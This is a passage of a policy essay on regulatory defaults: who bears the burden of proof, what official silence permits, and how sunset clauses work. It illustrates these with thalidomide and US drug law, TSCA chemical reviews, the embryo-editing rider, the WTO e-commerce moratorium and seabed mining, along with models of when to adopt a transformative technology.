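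In their second test, Bostrom and Ord imagine that a poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Scientists can cancel the damage with a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence, and it seems clear that people should accept it. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. People will then become more intelligent than they were before the accident unless somebody adds new poison to the water, which Bostrom and Ord think would be absurd. If the higher level of intelligence is worth keeping, there is a strong case that the therapy would have been worthwhile even without the accident.

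In the story, keeping the status quo is different from doing nothing. People have to act to keep their present intelligence when the poison arrives, and they would have to act again to stop it from rising when the poison disappears.

To apply this test to a technology, suppose its present pace of development is 100. An earthquake damages chip factories, which would reduce the pace to 80, so the government introduces a permanent tax credit that adds 20. Once the factories recover, the pace will rise to 120 unless the government repeals the credit. An official who would introduce the credit and later keep it, because 120 seemed better than 100, has a reason to support the credit even without an earthquake.

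The test can also favour slowing down. Suppose a glut of cheap chips would raise the pace from 100 to 120, and the government introduces a permanent testing requirement that lowers it by 20. When the glut ends, the pace will fall to 80 unless the government repeals the requirement. An official who would keep the requirement because it slows the pace has a reason to support it now, even without a glut.

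An official might want to keep both the tax credit and the testing requirement. If these answers were judgements about pace, they would imply that 120 and 80 are both better than 100. More likely, the official dislikes repealing laws. Because the final question in each story is whether to leave something alone, omission bias could distort the answer.

### Reasons to keep the present pace

One reply to the reversal test is that change is disruptive. Bostrom and Ord point out that the metric system is better than the one Americans use, but that the disruption of switching might outweigh the benefits. They also accept that it may be best to leave human height alone, because clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people of the present height. Changing the pace of a technology could similarly waste half-built data centres or leave trained staff without work. Such losses are a better argument for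 changing the pace gradually than for never changing it, because they occur once while the benefits may last for years.

Another reply is that changing the pace of development may have unexpected consequences. Bostrom and Ord answer that surprises can be good as well as bad, so uncertainty favours the status quo only when the expected losses exceed the expected gains. Irreversible harm may deserve extra weight. However, even a steady pace of development changes the world, because each year brings more powerful products. People who fear unfamiliar risks may therefore have a reason to slow development.

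The present level may also be the result of long adaptation. Human hearts are probably about the right size for our bodies, because people with much larger or smaller hearts would have been less likely to survive. Similarly, schools, courts and safety laboratories may have adjusted to how fast new products arrive. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of argument only if conditions have stayed much the same, there has been enough time to find the best level, and the process selected for what is good for people. A recent technology whose pace keeps changing is unlikely to meet the first two conditions. Competition between companies may fail the third, because it rewards profits even when some of the harm falls on the public.

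### Harms permitted and benefits withheld

The argument that a government is responsible for what it allows applies equally to a government that forbids too much, because keeping a prohibition is as much a choice as keeping a permission. If a regulator takes an extra year to approve a medicine, it can foresee that some patients will die while they wait, it could approve the medicine sooner, and its own rule keeps the medicine off the market. Sunstein and Vermeule mention the pesticide DDT, which carries risks but has also been effective against malaria.

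Suppose a new technology would save 1,000 lives a year but has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that kills 50,000 people. An extra year of testing would halve that chance. Waiting would lead to 1,000 deaths that the technology would have prevented, and the testing would prevent an average of 250, so an official who counted only expected deaths would release the technology now. If the accident would kill 500,000 people, the testing would prevent an average of 2,500 deaths, and the same official would wait. The government is equally responsible in both cases. If governments are responsible for what they allow, officials have to make this comparison, but the result depends on the numbers, so the responsibility argument alone cannot show that either racing or restraint is right.

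People who distinguish between doing and allowing harm may not treat the losses from permitting a dangerous product and from banning a life-saving one equally. In the first case the manufacturer causes the harm, while in the second the government stops other people from helping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Matthew Hanser considers preventing a rescue worse than merely allowing harm if whoever prevents it does not own the resources the victim needs. A government does not usually own the medicines it bans, so on this view a ban could be harder to justify than a permission that leads to just as many deaths.

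*Doing, Allowing, and the State* suggests a reply in its discussion of laws that restrict people's right to defend themselves by force. Some people will be harmed because they obeyed these laws, but the state does not wrong them if the restrictions are imposed fairly on everyone and make each person safer. A general rule that new products must pass a safety test could meet this standard, whereas a rule designed to protect established companies from competitors would not.

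## Burden of proof: when official silence permits and when it forbids

Requiring new products to pass a general safety test sets a prohibitive default, so official silence keeps a product off the market, whereas under a permissive default it can go on sale. The choice between the two matters because officials are often silent, whether they lack staff, are waiting for evidence or would rather not decide. It would hardly matter if they always made the right decision in time.

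The burden of proof is separate from the default. Whoever bears it has to supply convincing evidence and loses if the evidence falls short. Companies usually bear it under a prohibitive default and governments under a permissive one, but not always. From 1938 to 1962, US drug companies had to give the government evidence that a new drug was safe, yet they could start selling it if officials did not object within 60 days.

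The United States has changed the meaning of silence for both drugs and chemicals, as a licensing law for AI models would.

| US rule | What the company has to provide | What happens if officials are silent |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs, 1938 to 1962 | Evidence of safety | The company may sell the drug after 60 days. |
| New drugs since 1962 | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | The company may not sell the drug. |
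| New chemicals before 2016 | Advance notice | The company may start production after 90 days. |
| New chemicals since 2016 | Information for a government review | The company may not start production. |

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known argument for prohibitive defaults, although its weaker versions do not require one. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) gives the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration as an example of a weak version. Under the declaration, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This allows a government to act on incomplete evidence but does not shift the burden of proof. Sunstein considers the weak version a truism, though a useful one against people who demand certainty. In one poll, nearly a fifth of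 Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until it was sure to be a problem.

The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, goes further. It calls for precautionary measures against any activity that threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. How strict this rule is depends largely on what that person has to prove. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, told a US Senate subcommittee that risky activities should wait until scientific evidence showed that the damage would not occur, a standard few products could ever meet.

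Thierer's argument about trial and error, by contrast, counts against requiring evidence of safety before launch. If he is right, some of the evidence about a product does not exist until people use it, so a company that had to supply it first could never launch even a safe product. But trial and error works only if there is time to correct mistakes, which explains Thierer's exceptions for irreversible and catastrophic harms. He and a moderate supporter of precaution may therefore agree about the extreme cases and disagree mainly about how many technologies are extreme cases.

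#### Whether the strong version forbids everything

Sunstein's main objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle is that it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". He takes it to demand regulation of anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. But regulation creates possible risks too, so the principle would also forbid the regulation it demands. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Some substitutes for asbestos also cause cancer. Strict limits on arsenic may make public water so expensive that people dig private wells, which can contain more arsenic. Long drug trials protect patients from dangerous medicines but deprive others of useful ones.

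Sunstein argues that people find the precautionary principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. They do this partly because they are loss averse, assume that nature is benign, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Governments are also selective about which risks they guard against. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has been more cautious about mad cow disease in beef and donated blood.

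Sachs (2011) gives the main reply in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*. He thinks Sunstein chose an extreme definition of the principle that is easy to attack. In Sachs's version, the government presumes that it should regulate an activity that poses a serious threat, but the person who wants to carry it out can overcome that presumption without proving that there is no risk. The legislature decides what the applicant must show, which could even be that the benefits exceed the costs.

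Sachs points out that American law already works this way in many areas, including pesticides, hazardous waste sites and airports. His clearest example is medicine, where every US state forbids people to practise as doctors until they prove they are qualified. Licensing protects patients from unqualified doctors, but it also puts lives at risk by reducing the number of doctors in places that have too few. Legislators were still able to decide that untrained surgeons were the greater danger.

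The example shows that a legislature can adopt the strong version without contradicting itself. However, legislators had to judge which danger was greater without guidance from the principle, so Sunstein is right that the principle alone cannot select the activities that need permission. Sachs accepts much of this. He does not want to apply the principle to every risk, and he leaves the standard of proof to legislation.

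Sachs also argues that weighing every risk can itself lead to paralysis. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban two years later. The law required the agency to prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk and to choose the least burdensome remedy. The court read this as a duty to analyse a series of milder alternatives, and an agency that must complete an analysis with no natural end is likely to lose.

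Sunstein's psychological argument has a counterpart too. The law professor David Dana, whom Sachs cites, argues that people tend to avoid certain, immediate losses even when accepting them would prevent larger but uncertain losses later. A precautionary rule can correct for this. Which bias is stronger probably varies with the technology. For example, a company can easily count its lost sales in advance, while patients seldom know about a medicine that nobody developed.

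*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, published in *Risk Analysis*, examines a formal argument by the philosopher Martin Peterson that the precautionary principle cannot tell people which action to choose without breaking other accepted rules of rational choice. He argues that it can only guide people's beliefs or help them choose between other principles. This would be a serious problem for an official who used the principle to make the final decision about a product. It is less serious for a default, which settles only what happens until officials decide, because they can use any method to make that decision.

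A default can fall between a complete ban and complete permission. Sachs suggests that a product could be subject to warnings, worker protections or limits on where people may use it until the company meets its burden of proof. Sunstein similarly proposes that weak evidence should lead to more research, stronger evidence to public disclosure and still stronger evidence to controls.

### Comparing expected losses

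A simple calculation shows what the choice of default depends on. Suppose a new product has a probability *p* of being harmful, and let *H* be the harm it would do if harmful and *B* the benefit it would bring if safe. Regulators make the right decision in time with probability *a*, and otherwise the default stands.

Society loses when regulators fail to stop a harmful product that is permitted by default or fail to approve a safe one that is prohibited by default.

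Expected loss under permission = (1 − *a*)*pH*

Expected loss under prohibition = (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)*B*

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the product is harmful, the harm would be 1,000, the benefit would be 10, and regulators have a 50 percent chance of deciding correctly in time. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 10 under default permission and 0.5 × 0.98 × 10 = 4.9 under default prohibition. Prohibition is the better default here, even though there is a 98 percent chance that the product is safe.

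Because *a* is the same in both formulas, better regulators reduce both losses without changing which is larger. Prohibition is better when *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *H*), which is just under 1 percent in this example. Two experts who put the chance of harm at 0.5 percent and 2 percent would recommend opposite defaults, and for a new technology there may be no data to settle their disagreement. Thierer's exceptions fit this formula because *p* or *H* is unusually large in each of them.

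Regulators may be better at one kind of decision than the other. A company that needs approval has a strong incentive to send in data and press for an answer, while one that already has permission may prefer that nobody looks too closely. But an agency that has to approve every product may fall behind, whereas one that only has to stop dangerous products can concentrate on the few that look suspicious. The table varies only the chance of a correct decision in time.

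| Chance of stopping a harmful product in time | Chance of approving a safe product in time | Expected loss under permission | Expected loss under prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10 | 4.9 |
| 80% | 50% | 4 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 10% | 10 | 8.8 |

In the second row, permission becomes slightly better because regulators are good at catching harmful products. In the third, prohibition is still better, even though regulators approve only one safe product in ten on time. Permission would be better in the third row if the product were less dangerous. With *H* at 100 instead of 1,000, the losses would be 1 under permission and 8.8 under prohibition.

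The formulas treat a late decision the same as no decision. That exaggerates the loss under prohibition, because a safe product that regulators approve a year late still brings benefits afterwards. It also exaggerates the loss under permission if regulators can withdraw a harmful product before it has done all its damage, and whether they can is often the most important fact about a new technology.

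### Irreversible harm and learning

When people can learn more by waiting, a decision they cannot undo has a hidden drawback, because they lose the chance to use what they would have learned. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

Suppose the chance of harm in the example is only 0.5 percent. Launching the product now has an expected value of 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95, so it is better than never launching. Now suppose a year's delay would reveal for certain whether the product is harmful but would reduce the benefit from 10 to 9. Society would then launch the product only if it was safe, so waiting would have an expected value of 0.995 × 9, or about 8.96, which is better than launching now.

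Either of two changes would reverse this conclusion. If regulators could recall a harmful product after it had done 100 of damage, launching now would be worth 9.45, slightly more than waiting. If nobody learned anything during the year, waiting would be worth about 3.96, less than launching now. Waiting is therefore better only if the harm is hard to undo and there is a good chance of learning about it in the meantime.

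#### How slowly to adopt a transformative technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. The new technology improves faster than the old one but may have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the new technology cannot go back to the old one. The damage is proportional to how capable the new technology has become.

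In each industry, a planner acting for society should adopt the technology once

gain in current output > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *D*

Here *μ* is the current estimate of the chance that the technology is the disastrous kind, and *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is. The chance that the industry could not switch back is *η*, and *D* is the present value of what it would then lose.

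Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, an average wait of 20 years for the disaster and a 50 percent chance of being unable to switch back. At the start, an industry that adopts the technology therefore has about a 0.5 percent chance per year (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5) of being trapped in a disaster. Even in the least exposed industries, the loss from being trapped, *D*, is 50 times annual output, so the expected cost of adopting at the start is a quarter of the industry's output.

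As years pass without a disaster, the planner's estimate of the chance that the technology is disastrous falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. Adoption is slow at first and then speeds up. If the technology raises the growth rate from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, it takes about 40 years for every industry to adopt it.

If the new technology instead grows by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. By the paper's formula, the first industries adopt this faster technology after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one, but the most exposed industries wait much longer. A technology that improves quickly also becomes more dangerous quickly. With fast growth, most of the benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. This result holds only when the damage from a disaster would exceed the value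 of what the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative and rest partly on assumptions that favour delay. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting loses nothing at first. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If Thierer is right that people learn mainly through use, they learn less and lose more by delaying. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use in a few industries might be a valuable experiment, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation could prevent misuse. Their model also has only one economy, so it leaves out the risk that a foreign rival adopts the technology first.

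Private companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order. Disinformation, for example, could be profitable for social media companies but disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax on the technology would delay adoption but not change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a "regulatory sandbox", which permits use by default in industries with low potential damage and prohibits it in the others until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation when companies do not bear the full damage.

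#### Speed limits

A government can also set a default for how fast a technology may grow. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about its technology both by expanding it and by waiting. Expanding may cause irreversible harm, while waiting delays the benefits. Some side effects take time to appear, however many people use the product.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may expand in each period that the regulator adjusts as new information arrives. For example, a company might be free to serve 1,000 customers in the first year and 10,000 in the second, unless the first year's results were worrying. If officials did nothing, the company could expand up to the cap but no further.

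A speed limit provably gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. The company can always go slower than the limit. Because it cares less than society does about possible harm, it will do so only if it has learned something that makes caution worthwhile for society too. A speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later, so it does not depend on a promise that a future government might break.

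The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce an absolute cap. It also concerns a single company. Rivals in a race might each try to hide how far they had expanded, and a cap in one country would not bind companies in another.

### Thalidomide and the reversal of the drug default

In 1960 the US company Richardson-Merrell applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative, under the name Kevadon. Companies were already selling the drug in dozens of countries, and some doctors recommended it for morning sickness. *50 Years Ago*, an FDA history by Pat Clarke, explains that a 1938 law let a company sell a drug 60 days after filing an application if the agency did not object.

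The application went to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer the FDA had recently hired. She found the evidence of safety incomplete and kept asking for more, including evidence that the drug was safe during pregnancy. By treating the application as incomplete, she kept the 60 days from running out. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz reported that he suspected thalidomide of causing severe malformations in babies, and an Australian obstetrician, William McBride, independently came to suspect the same. By March 1962 many countries had banned the drug. It had harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom were born with shortened or missing limbs.

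The Americans who took thalidomide received it through another permissive rule. The 60-day period applied to sales, which Kelsey could hold up by asking questions. Companies could start trials without asking the FDA, and could hand out experimental drugs to doctors with almost no federal oversight. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that Richardson-Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported having babies with deformities.

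Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to regulate drugs more strictly was losing momentum until he alerted the press to thalidomide in July 1962. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments the same year. A new drug now needed the FDA's explicit approval, and the agency had 180 days to review an application. Companies had to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also had to send the FDA a detailed plan before testing a drug on patients.

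#### The case against the 1962 law

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the 1962 law a second thalidomide disaster. It argues that thalidomide's problem was safety, which the FDA already had the power to assess, whereas the law's main new requirement was proof of effectiveness. It also quotes two drug researchers who believe the tests of the time would have missed the danger even under the new rules.

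Cato repeats a former colleague's claim that Kelsey disliked making decisions and had asked for more information partly because she had lost some of the company's papers. The claim is second-hand and hard to verify, but if true, it shows how much the outcome depended on one person. Under the rule at the time, a reviewer who avoided decisions by staying silent would have let thalidomide onto the market. The 1962 rule would have kept it off in that case, along with any useful drug awaiting that reviewer's decision.

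Cato's strongest evidence is the fall in new drug approvals after the 1962 law. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that approvals after 1962 were 61 percent below what they would otherwise have been. Tantibanchachai reports that annual approvals averaged 46.2 before the law and 15.7 in the following decade. Peltzman concluded that the law had kept out good drugs as well as useless ones, much as an arbitrary quota would. The average cost of developing an approved drug also rose, from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion in the 2000s and early 2010s, adjusted for inflation.

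These numbers suggest serious harm, but they do not show how much of it came from reversing the default. The 1962 law also required proof of effectiveness and introduced stricter rules for trials, and Cato blames the effectiveness requirement for most of the delay. Congress could have reversed the default without that requirement, by having the FDA approve each drug for safety alone. Companies might also have become more cautious after thalidomide without any new law, and the rise in costs over several decades probably has many other causes. The number of drugs is also an imperfect measure of what patients lost, because one important medicine can save more lives than ten minor ones.

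It is also unclear how much safer the law made drugs. Cato knows of no published study showing that drugs have become safer since 1962. Such a study would be difficult because nobody can observe the harm that rejected drugs would have done. The benefits of a prohibitive default are therefore as hard to see as the inventions that Thierer says it prevents.

American drug law has never been entirely prohibitive. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one purpose, doctors may prescribe it for others, and more than one in five outpatient prescriptions are for such unapproved uses. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used an emergency exception to release the new mRNA vaccines before full approval. Well over 100 million Americans received a dose in the eight months before the first full approval. A prohibitive default does less harm when officials can lift it quickly in an emergency, but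 an official must still be willing to grant the exception.

### New chemicals in the United States

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 set a permissive default for industrial chemicals. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before it started making a new chemical and could go ahead if the agency did nothing. Sachs wrote in 2011 that companies had introduced 84,000 chemicals into commerce and that basic toxicity data did not exist for the vast majority of them. One would expect this if companies gained nothing from testing their own products, since they could continue without the data and test results could give the EPA a reason to intervene.

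Members of both houses of Congress introduced reform bills in 2010, but Congress did not change the default until 2016. A company now has to wait until the EPA formally determines the new chemical's risk to health and the environment.

From 2017 to 2022, the EPA typically finished less than 10 percent of its new-chemical reviews within the 90-day period, according to *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The figure covers only completed reviews and does not show how late the overdue ones were. The EPA told GAO that the delays were mainly due to a lack of staff and other resources. In 2024 it drew up a plan to recruit and keep more staff, but it paused the plan after a reorganisation in October 2025. GAO's recommendation on workforce planning was still open in February 2026.

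The EPA was also late with chemicals already on the market. The 2016 law required it to review an initial group of ten, and it missed all but one of the deadlines after the first stage. An existing chemical generally stays in use until the EPA restricts it, whereas a late review keeps a new chemical out of production. The same shortage of staff therefore protects old products from new ones. If a company invents a safer substitute for a toxic solvent, the substitute may have to wait while the solvent remains on sale. However, substitutes are not always safer, as the case of asbestos shows.

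The delays resemble the third row of the earlier table, where regulators rarely approve a safe product on time. In that case, whether prohibition is still worthwhile depends on how dangerous a typical new chemical is compared with its benefits. More reviewers would reduce the loss without restoring the old default. Returning to the old default would speed up production, but nobody would learn more about the chemicals as a result.

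Missed deadlines measure only the downside of the 2016 change. To measure its benefit, researchers would need to compare the share of new chemicals that the EPA restricted before and after 2016, and then estimate how much harm the additional restrictions prevented. Even the comparison could mislead, because companies may withdraw a doubtful chemical during a long review or decide not to submit it at all, and neither would count as a restriction. The agency may also restrict a harmless chemical because it lacks the staff to examine it properly.

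Congress considered changing the law again in 2026. In August, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners urged the Senate not to weaken it, warning that a weaker law would expose children to toxic chemicals (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026). The Democrats won both houses in the November elections. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, expected that the outgoing Congress might still renew the EPA's power to charge fees but would probably not make more substantive changes. If no bill passes, companies will still have to wait for the EPA's determination before making a new chemical.

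## Sunset clauses and other rules that expire unless renewed

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. For example, the EPA's power to charge companies for reviewing new chemicals has an end date, although its duty to review them does not. Rules can include deadlines in several other ways, and inaction has a different result under each.

| Device | What it does | What happens if nobody acts |
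|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Ends a rule on a set date | The rule ends. |
| Review clause | Tells officials to study a rule by a set date | The rule continues, even if nobody does the study. |
| Delayed start date | Postpones a new rule | The rule takes effect on the date. |
| Moratorium | Suspends an activity | The activity may resume when the period ends. If there is no end date, the suspension continues. |
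| Trigger | Sets an outcome in case negotiators miss a deadline | The outcome takes effect. |

A moratorium with an end date contains a sunset clause, so the two categories overlap. Examples include proposals in the US Congress to bar states from regulating AI for a fixed number of years.

### How an expiry date changes the bargaining

A permanent rule stays in force unless its opponents have enough votes to repeal it, whereas a rule with a sunset clause lapses unless its supporters have enough votes to renew it, and anyone with a veto can block the renewal. The expiry date changes the reversion point (what applies if nothing is passed) from the existing rule to whatever would apply without that rule.

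In the earlier example of a legislature, the deciding member wants a strictness of 50 and only the committee chair can make proposals. If the existing rule is permanent and has a strictness of 45, a chair who wants 90 can get at most 55, and a chair who wants 10 can get no change at all. If the rule is about to expire with nothing to replace it, the deciding member would accept either 90 or 10 over a strictness of zero, so each chair gets what she wants. A sunset clause therefore gives more power to whoever controls the agenda on the expiry date, and the legislators who write the clause may be unable to predict who that will be.

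A sunset clause helps opponents of a rule, whether the rule restricts a technology or permits it, because the rule ends unless officials renew it. The US ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" expired in September 2004, ten years after it began, and gun makers could resume sales without a vote to repeal it. The European Union approves the active ingredients of pesticides for limited periods, so manufacturers need a renewal to keep selling them. The expiry date for the weedkiller glyphosate forced officials to make a decision, but they kept it on the market. When its approval was about to expire in 2022, the EU's scientific assessment was late and the European Commission extended the approval for a year. In 2023 member states did not reach the required majority for or against renewal, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years.

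### Arguments and evidence

The law professor Jacob Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary laws are especially suitable for newly recognised risks, because legislators can respond before they know much about a risk and decide again when they know more. A temporary law is usually easier to pass, because doubters give up less by agreeing to it, but supporters have to do the political work of passing it again. Fernandez and Rodrik describe how voters can reject a good reform because they do not know who will gain. A temporary law might help by giving voters a trial period in which to find out.

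Sofia Ranchordás makes a related case in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). She argues that regulators of new technologies lack information and that their rules can quickly become obsolete, so they should make more use of sunset clauses and legal experiments, with an evaluation at the end. Her argument depends on the evaluation, because an expiry date produces no information by itself. If Thierer is right about trial and error, legislators may have little more evidence when a ban expires than they had when they passed it.

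One objection to sunset clauses is that renewal becomes routine. Of the 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act that had expiry dates, Congress made 14 permanent in 2006. It extended another, which covered business records, but let a later extension lapse in March 2020. Some expiry dates also have little practical effect, because Congress often keeps funding programmes after their authorisations expire. The Congressional Budget Office (2024) counted about $516 billion in spending that year on activities whose authorisations had expired.

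Each renewal also gives lobbyists more work. Congress created a tax credit for company research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), the law professor Rebecca Kysar argues that expiry dates let politicians collect support from the same beneficiaries repeatedly. Companies may also stop investing when they cannot predict whether a rule will be renewed. According to the American Wind Energy Association, new US wind power installations fell by between 73 and 93 percent in the years after a tax credit lapsed in 1999, 2001 and 2003. These figures overstate the total loss, because part of the fall came from developers rushing to finish projects before the deadline.

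The broadest evidence on renewal comes from US states. In 1976 Colorado became the first to set expiry dates for many of its agencies, with a review before each date, and about three dozen states had adopted similar laws by the early 1980s. A 1982 survey by Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted the idea, found that legislatures had abolished roughly one in five of the agencies they reviewed and had renewed fewer than half without significant changes. That is more abolition than one would expect if renewal were routine, but many of the abolished bodies were minor boards with few defenders. The reviews also took a lot of staff time. Richard Kearney's survey *Sunset* (1990) found that about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws.

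These studies cannot separate the effect of the expiry date from that of the review. A legislature that studied an agency carefully might have changed it even without threatening to close it. Politicians can also use the threat of closure as leverage in unrelated disputes. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the state board that licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, had been willing to force a special session to get votes on property taxes and on which toilets transgender people could use. The governor called one, and legislators then renewed the board.

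### Editing human embryos

Since December 2015, Congress has attached a rider, a condition on how an agency may spend its money, to the FDA's annual budget that blocks clinical trials using embryos with deliberate heritable genetic changes. Normally, researchers may start a trial of a new treatment 30 days after the FDA receives their application, unless the agency objects. The rider forbids the FDA to acknowledge applications for these trials and treats them as never received, so the 30 days cannot begin. Frances Kelsey used a similar method to keep the FDA's review period for thalidomide from running out.

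The rider legally lapses with each budget unless Congress renews it, and Congress has kept renewing it. The drafting process favours renewal because staff usually start from the previous year's text, so the rider stays in unless somebody decides to remove it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft, and the full Appropriations Committee restored it within weeks.

Congress has renewed the rider each year without distinguishing between the uses it blocks. Besides embryo editing, the rider blocks mitochondrial replacement, which can prevent a mother from passing on certain serious diseases. Britain legalised the procedure in 2015, and doctors there reported in July 2025 that eight babies had been born after it. A member of Congress who wanted to allow mitochondrial replacement but not embryo editing would have to get an exception into a large spending bill.

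According to *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026), the temporary budget that Trump signed on 2 September 2026 funds federal agencies until 11 December at the latest. Temporary budgets normally carry over the previous year's conditions, so the rider probably remains in force until then. If it lapsed while the FDA stayed open, the agency could still block each embryo-editing trial, but it would have to object within 30 days.

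### Customs duties on electronic transmissions

In 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promised to continue their practice of not charging customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films. This moratorium restricted governments and left companies free to trade. It needed renewal about every two years, usually at a conference of trade ministers, and it lapsed after conferences collapsed in 1999 and 2003. Jose (2026) explains in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* that disputes about other matters caused these lapses. Members restored the moratorium in 2001 and 2004.

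Renewal became harder as digital trade grew. The promise had cost governments little in 1998, when companies sold few products electronically, but some developing countries came to see it as a loss of tax revenue and of freedom to set policy. Because renewal required consensus, any member could also block it to win concessions on other issues. In 2022 India, Indonesia, South Africa and others threatened to block an extension. Members then agreed, for the first time, that the promise would expire on a set date, 31 March 2024, unless they extended it. Their next decision moved the expiry to the 2026 conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first, and did not mention another renewal.

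The final dispute at the conference in Cameroon in March 2026 was mainly about how long an extension should last. The United States wanted one until the end of 2030. The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an agreement among 164 members. Jose reports that those two countries wanted two years, while the German broadcaster DW reports that Brazil also offered four years with a review halfway through. DW adds that Brazil objected partly in protest over a separate dispute about agriculture. The conference therefore ended without an extension, even though the governments involved would all have accepted one of some length.

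The moratorium remained lapsed in the autumn. Turkey had said in May that it would not block a temporary extension, but the WTO's General Council met in October without reaching a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026) says the WTO has made little progress across its work because governments are preoccupied with wars, energy prices and tariffs. The next ministerial conference is not due until 2028, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026).

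The expiry has given governments more freedom to charge duties but has changed their behaviour less. Jose does not expect many countries to start charging them soon, because it is hard to tax a download at a border. That difficulty probably did more to prevent duties than the moratorium itself, which members could not enforce through the WTO's dispute procedure. In March, 67 members agreed on interim arrangements for a separate e-commerce agreement that bans such duties among them, and 23 members announced a similar commitment starting on 8 May. These commitments cover fewer members than the moratorium did, but their terms are clearer. Both apply to the value of a film as well as to its transmission, an interpretation that some other WTO members had resisted.

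### The two-year trigger for seabed mining

Companies that want to mine the international seabed under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea need approval from the International Seabed Authority. Mining is therefore prohibited by default, and countries that oppose it could preserve that default by never agreeing on rules for approval. A 1994 agreement therefore included a trigger. UiT's *Nauru and Deep-Sea Minerals Exploitation* (2021) suggests that the trigger was meant to keep access to minerals open if the Authority's Council deadlocked.

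A state whose company intends to apply to mine can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the mining plan. The Pacific island state of Nauru made this request in June 2021 for Nauru Ocean Resources. The Council had not adopted rules for commercial mining when the deadline passed on 9 July 2023.

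The International Seabed Authority's *Co-Facilitators' Briefing Note to the Council* (2023) records broad agreement that, if the deadline for the rules was missed, the Council could still reject a mining plan after considering it, even though the treaty says "approve". Governments disagreed about whether it could postpone its decision until the rules were ready. Nauru (2023) argued that the treaty gave the Council no power to postpone. Others replied that the treaty allowed delay while members sought consensus, and that approving a mine without environmental standards would breach the duty to protect the sea. Some argued that the Council could finish drafting the rules without adopting them, which would prevent the trigger from applying.

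Another default approves a mining plan automatically if the Council's expert commission recommends it and the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days. To reject the plan, the Council needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its groups of states. Some governments therefore wanted to tell the commission not to recommend any plan before the rules were complete, so that no plan could pass through the Council's inaction.

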